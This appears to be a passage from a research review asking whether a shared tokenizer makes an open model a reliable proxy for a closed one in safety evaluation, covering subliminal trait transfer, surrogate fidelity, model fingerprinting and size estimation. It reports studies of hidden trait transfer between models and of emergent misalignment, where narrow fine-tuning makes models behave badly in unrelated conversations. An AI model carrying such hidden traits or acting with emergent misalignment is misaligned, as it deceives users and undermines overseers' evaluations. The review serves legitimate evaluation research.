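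Bolmo's training fits this account. Matching the vectors after four layers worked much better than matching them at the embedding layer. The early layers can evidently enlarge or shrink small differences between embeddings.

### The same tokenizer with different starting weights

The opposite kind of experiment keeps the tokenizer the same and changes the network. Subliminal learning is useful here because it seems to depend on what two networks have in common internally. A teacher model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. The student often acquires the teacher's preference.

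Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which limits what experiments on these models can show about the cause.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation, which relies on a shared initialization. A simplified derivation shows why that could matter. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and learning rate η, changes the student's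 weights by

*s* = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · *s* = η ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, Δ is no longer the difference between them and the argument fails, even if they share a tokenizer.

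Cloud and colleagues also reported no transfer between independently initialized models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models that share a tokenizer, varying the initialization and the order of the training data. The published versions with supposedly different initializations had started from the same weights, so the researchers trained two new ones. They also used OLMo models that differed in initialization or training corpus.

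They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students exceeded the highest control, and how much the probability typically rose in those students compared with their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median rise, percentage points |
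|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
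| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these conditions produced more successful students than chance would explain, so transfer does not require a shared initialization. Sharing it still made a clear difference in Pythia, where the median rise was three times as large with the same initialization as with the same data order. In OLMo, sharing the corpus helped slightly more than sharing the initialization. In both families, transfer was strongest by far when teacher and student had the same finished weights.

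The tokenizer's own effect remains unknown because Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, and the study includes no two models that have very different tokenizers but are otherwise matched. The models are also small, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some of the signal may not depend on deep internal similarities. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. These produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

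In another version of the experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its numbers. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The shared vocabulary makes direct transfer possible, because the teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even where the text is about something else. When the researchers restricted training to the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names, transfer from a smaller to a larger Pythia model almost disappeared.

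*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer of the preference.

They then tested whether such vectors correspond across models, using Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Adding a model's own vector for a trait usually helped it predict text that it had written with that trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When two versions of OLMo 3 shared a common origin, each version's vectors did help it predict the other's text. This fits the idea that related models represent a trait in compatible ways, although Qwen and OLMo differ in far more than their initialization.

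Failure to transfer a trait is poor evidence that two models are unrelated, because transfer depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students from the same base model as a cat-loving teacher. When they updated all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small set of added weights, it did so 87% of the time. They also found weak transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports no transfer of a skill between different base models. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's text counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control.

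Olmo's inner layers kept most of their abilities after the model switched to bytes, and Pythia models with the same tokenizer responded very differently to the same kind of training data. A shared tokenizer therefore gives two models the same pieces to assemble in their early layers, but that is not enough to expect the same computations in later layers.

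## Does a shared tokenizer help in choosing a proxy for a closed model?

An evaluator who wants to know why a closed model gives an unsafe answer cannot inspect its activations, but can study a similar open model and apply the findings. A shared tokenizer is a better reason to choose a particular open model for some kinds of evaluation than for others. It is a tempting reason because outsiders can test for it through an API.

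### How well open models stand in for closed ones

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions with a fixed set of answers. In their main test, each prompt contains a passage and a yes-or-no question. They measured how strongly a model leans towards "yes" on a prompt *x*:

ℓ(*x*) = log *p*(yes | *x*) − log *p*(no | *x*)

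They then deleted one sentence *i* at a time and recorded the change:

Δℓ(*x*, *i*) = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without *i*)

If deleting a sentence lowers ℓ from 2.0 to 0.5, that sentence's contribution, Δℓ, is 1.5. Two models have similar answers if their values of ℓ correlate, and similar reasons for them if their values of Δℓ correlate. The median squared correlation between models was 0.72 for answers. For reasons, it was 0.45 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.17 when they deleted single words. Noise explains little of the difference between models' reasons, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or more.

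Sharing a tokenizer did not guarantee a good match. GPT-4o's answers correlated slightly better with those of Llama 3.3 70B (0.85) than with those of GPT-4.1 (0.84), although GPT-4.1 appears to share GPT-4o's vocabulary and Llama 3.3 does not. The smallest Qwen2.5 model matched every other model poorly, including the larger Qwen2.5 models. None of the open models in the study uses GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the results cannot show whether gpt-oss would have been a better proxy.

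Similar internals can also be misleading when choosing a proxy. The open models spread their attention over the prompt in much the same way (median agreement 0.90), but these patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002).

The best open proxy for GPT-4o was Qwen2.5-14B. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap rule. On the other prompts, Qwen identified it 47% of the time. A proxy's explanations may therefore be good for some prompts and poor for others. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well the proxy agrees with the closed model for each use, but they tested only classification tasks, not safety evaluations.

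### Tests that depend on how text is cut

A tokenizer match matters most when the test depends on token boundaries, as tests involving spelling do. Bolmo did better than Olmo 3 on questions about characters, and misspellings affected the TokSuite models to different degrees.

A model's arithmetic can depend on how its tokenizer groups digits. Mistral NeMo, for example, lost most of its arithmetic ability after receiving Llama 3's tokenizer. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Gemma 2 may therefore make different mistakes from a model whose tokenizer groups digits in threes.

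Tokenizers also differ widely on some scripts. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) reports that Llama 4's tokenizer uses an average of 5.88 tokens per word in Tamil and 4.58 in Malayalam. Llama 4 uses 2.3 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct a Tamil sentence. These figures measure how finely the tokenizer splits text, not how many errors the model makes, but they are a reason to doubt Llama 4 as a proxy for Gemini on Tamil prompts.

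Even a refusal test's results can depend on the tokenizer if its prompts contain unusual strings. When GlitchPatch replaced the glitch tokens in harmful requests, models gave fewer unsafe responses.

For all these tests, an open model with the closed model's tokenizer is the better starting point. The two models may still fail on different strings, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do, because training also affects which strings fail.

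### Tests of dispositions

A disposition is a general tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or deceiving users. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, concludes that post-training is the main influence on how a model balances safety against usefulness.

The same study gave open base models and their distilled versions the same adversarial prompts and compared their last hidden vectors. Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 left these vectors nearly at right angles to the base model's, while another distillation method, IDA, kept them closely aligned. The R1 versions start from the base model's weights and keep nearly all of its vocabulary, so neither a shared tokenizer nor shared ancestry ensures that two models represent a harmful request in the same way.

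No published study seems to measure, scenario by scenario, whether safety results carry over from gpt-oss to OpenAI's closed models, or from Gemma to Gemini. The closest is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which is about emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

The researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o on all six of their benchmarks, then fine-tuned 12 open models in an equivalent way, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, whose tokenizers do not extend GPT-4o's, showed it consistently. The gpt-oss models did not, although their tokenizer does extend GPT-4o's. An evaluator who chose a proxy for GPT-4o by tokenizer would probably have missed the effect.

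The tokenizer probably did not make the difference. Larger models were more susceptible, and so were models that were better aligned before the fine-tuning. The two affected models have 671 and 235 billion parameters, while the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Developers' documents are the best evidence of what an open model shares with closed ones, but they leave out a lot. OpenAI says the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) puts GPT-4o's vocabulary at 200,019 tokens and calls the gpt-oss tokenizer structurally identical. OpenAI lists 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, and the 1,069 extra tokens include those for its chat format, so the two tokenizers should split ordinary text the same way.

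OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from the gpt-oss pretraining data. These shared filters are probably more relevant than the vocabulary for a test of dangerous knowledge. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that gpt-oss's post-training used methods informed by o3 and other internal models, though the examples and weights may differ.

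Google's statements about Gemma are broader. *Gemma (base)*, from Google, says the first two generations were built from the same research and technology as Gemini. Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction*, a third-party tutorial, makes the same connection between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, so the two families' version numbers do not match. "Research and technology" could include anything from the architecture to the training software.

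| Component | gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models | Gemma 4 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | extends that of GPT-4o and o4-mini | the Gemma 4 model card lists 262,000 entries but no link to Gemini |
| Pretraining data | hazard filters from GPT-4o; overlap of the text unknown | broad categories for Gemma; overlap unknown |
| Architecture | 36 or 24 layers in gpt-oss; comparison with the closed models unknown | 30 to 60 layers in the Gemma 4 models; comparison with Gemini unknown |
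| Weights | no statement of shared weights | no statement of shared weights |
| Post-training | related methods; overlap of the examples unknown | same safety evaluations; overlap of the examples unknown |

The gpt-oss documents date from August 2025, so they cannot establish which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. GPT-5 failed to repeat an Abkhaz word found through the gpt-oss weights, which suggests that its vocabulary overlaps with that of gpt-oss.

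*The African Language Tax* (2026) notes that Gemini's tokenizer is unpublished, but that an endpoint counts the tokens in any text. An evaluator can therefore compare Gemini's counts with those from Gemma's published tokenizer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but the two models could still get different results. Google DeepMind also tested Gemma without safety filters, whereas a Gemini service may include them.

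Published scores suggest caution in using gpt-oss-120b as a proxy for OpenAI's closed models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and gave gpt-oss-120b an overall alignment score of 3.82 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for GPT-4o and 4.53 for GPT-5.2. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests AI agents, also found gpt-oss-120b substantially less safe than GPT-5.2. Judging GPT-5.2 by gpt-oss-120b would have underestimated its safety on both tests.

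The similar averages of gpt-oss and GPT-4o don't show that one model's failures predict the other's. If two models each fail 10 of 100 scenarios, they could share all ten failures or none, and chance alone would produce about one shared failure.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

An evaluator can look for further similarities by asking models trivial questions. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner asked most models each question 30 times at temperature 1, and the more expensive ones 15 times. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

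The answers are far from random. Asked for a number between 1 and 100 in English, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o divided its answers mainly between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner compared two models' answer distributions *p* and *q* by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), with *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2

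It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If one model always chooses 42 and the other chooses 42 and 47 equally often, it is 0.31. The distance between two models is its average over all questions and languages.

| Compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

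Bruckner then assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% for guessing. It identified 90% of the GPT models correctly, but only 55% of the Gemini models.

The test is better at checking a claimed identity. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, it rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. The error rate rose to 10.6% when the test used only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language. An evaluator who compared one unknown model with 164 wrong candidates would accept about 12 of them at the 7.3% error rate.

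A close match can point to a very good proxy. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its distance from the open model Qwen3-235B was only 0.141. That is about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. If the Palmyra endpoint does run Qwen's weights, researchers can study those weights directly.

The fingerprint combines the effects of the tokenizer, training data and post-training, so a similarity doesn't show which of them caused it. Heavy post-training can also hide a common origin. A Nemotron model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. The serving stack also affects the fingerprint, since 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers gave distances within the range seen between different models.

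Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, including OpenAI's o-series. The method in this form therefore cannot compare gpt-oss with o4-mini.

### Estimating a model's size

NightVision, a method from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), estimates the length of a model's hidden vectors, its number of layers and its number of parameters. It needs an API that returns the log-probability of each token the model generates.

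A model calculates all token scores from its final vector. If that vector has *d* numbers, a table of scores for many prompts and tokens can contain only about *d* independent patterns, however large the table is. NightVision samples replies to thousands of prompts until the same tokens have appeared for many of the prompts, then builds such a table from the tokens' log-probabilities and estimates *d* from the number of independent patterns.

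The number of layers, *L*, comes from the time *T* that the service takes to process a long prompt of *n* tokens:

*T* ≈ β*Ln*²*d* + α

The researchers fit the constants α and β on open models. They then solve the equation for *L* and calculate the parameter count from *L*, *d* and a typical architecture.

The average error for *d* was 23% on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The errors for depth and parameter count averaged up to 53% for models above three billion parameters. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, so an estimate 53% too high would be about 37, close to the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b. The Qwen3.5 models also needed different timing constants from the others, so an unfamiliar architecture or server could add to the error.

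The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The researchers did not test any closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates parameter counts from how many facts a model can recall, which requires only text answers.

Size and architecture matter for some uses of a proxy. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used proxies to estimate which training examples influenced a target model. Proxies with a similar architecture worked well, while those with different architectures could work much worse, even at a similar size. But all the proxies were trained on the target's training data, which outsiders rarely have.

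A size estimate is less useful for safety behaviour. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between a model's size and its safety. Safety increased with size among the Gemma models but decreased among the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama models.

### Matching each observation to a claim

An evaluator should first write down what the proxy is meant to predict, such as spelling errors, refusals or the reasons for an answer, and then collect observations relevant to that prediction.

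| Observation | Claim it supports | Record "cannot tell" if |
|---|---|---|
| The token-count differential stays constant over long, varied texts | the tokenizers cut text in the same way | counts are missing or change when the evaluator repeats a text |
| One-word answers differ no more than two samples from one model | the endpoints serve the same model or very similar ones | the distance also occurs between different models, or a model reasons first |
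| Size estimates agree | the models are of roughly similar size | the error range includes several candidates |
| The developer confirms shared weights | the models share a lineage | the developer mentions only shared research or technology |
| Both models fail the same scenarios more often than chance predicts | the proxy predicts failures on similar scenarios | there are too few failures to compare |
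| Deleting the same parts of a prompt changes both models' answers | the models rely on the same parts of that kind of prompt | the API gives no probabilities and there are too few samples to estimate them |

The last step is to run part of the planned evaluation on the closed model, the proposed proxy and a similarly capable open model with a different tokenizer. If the proxy predicts the closed model's results clearly better than the other open model does, the evaluator can use it for similar tests. If both predict them equally well, the tokenizer is no reason to prefer either. If the closed model is unavailable, a tokenizer match still supports cautious predictions about how it handles spelling or unusual strings, but the evaluator cannot tell whether the proxy matches it on deception or refusal.
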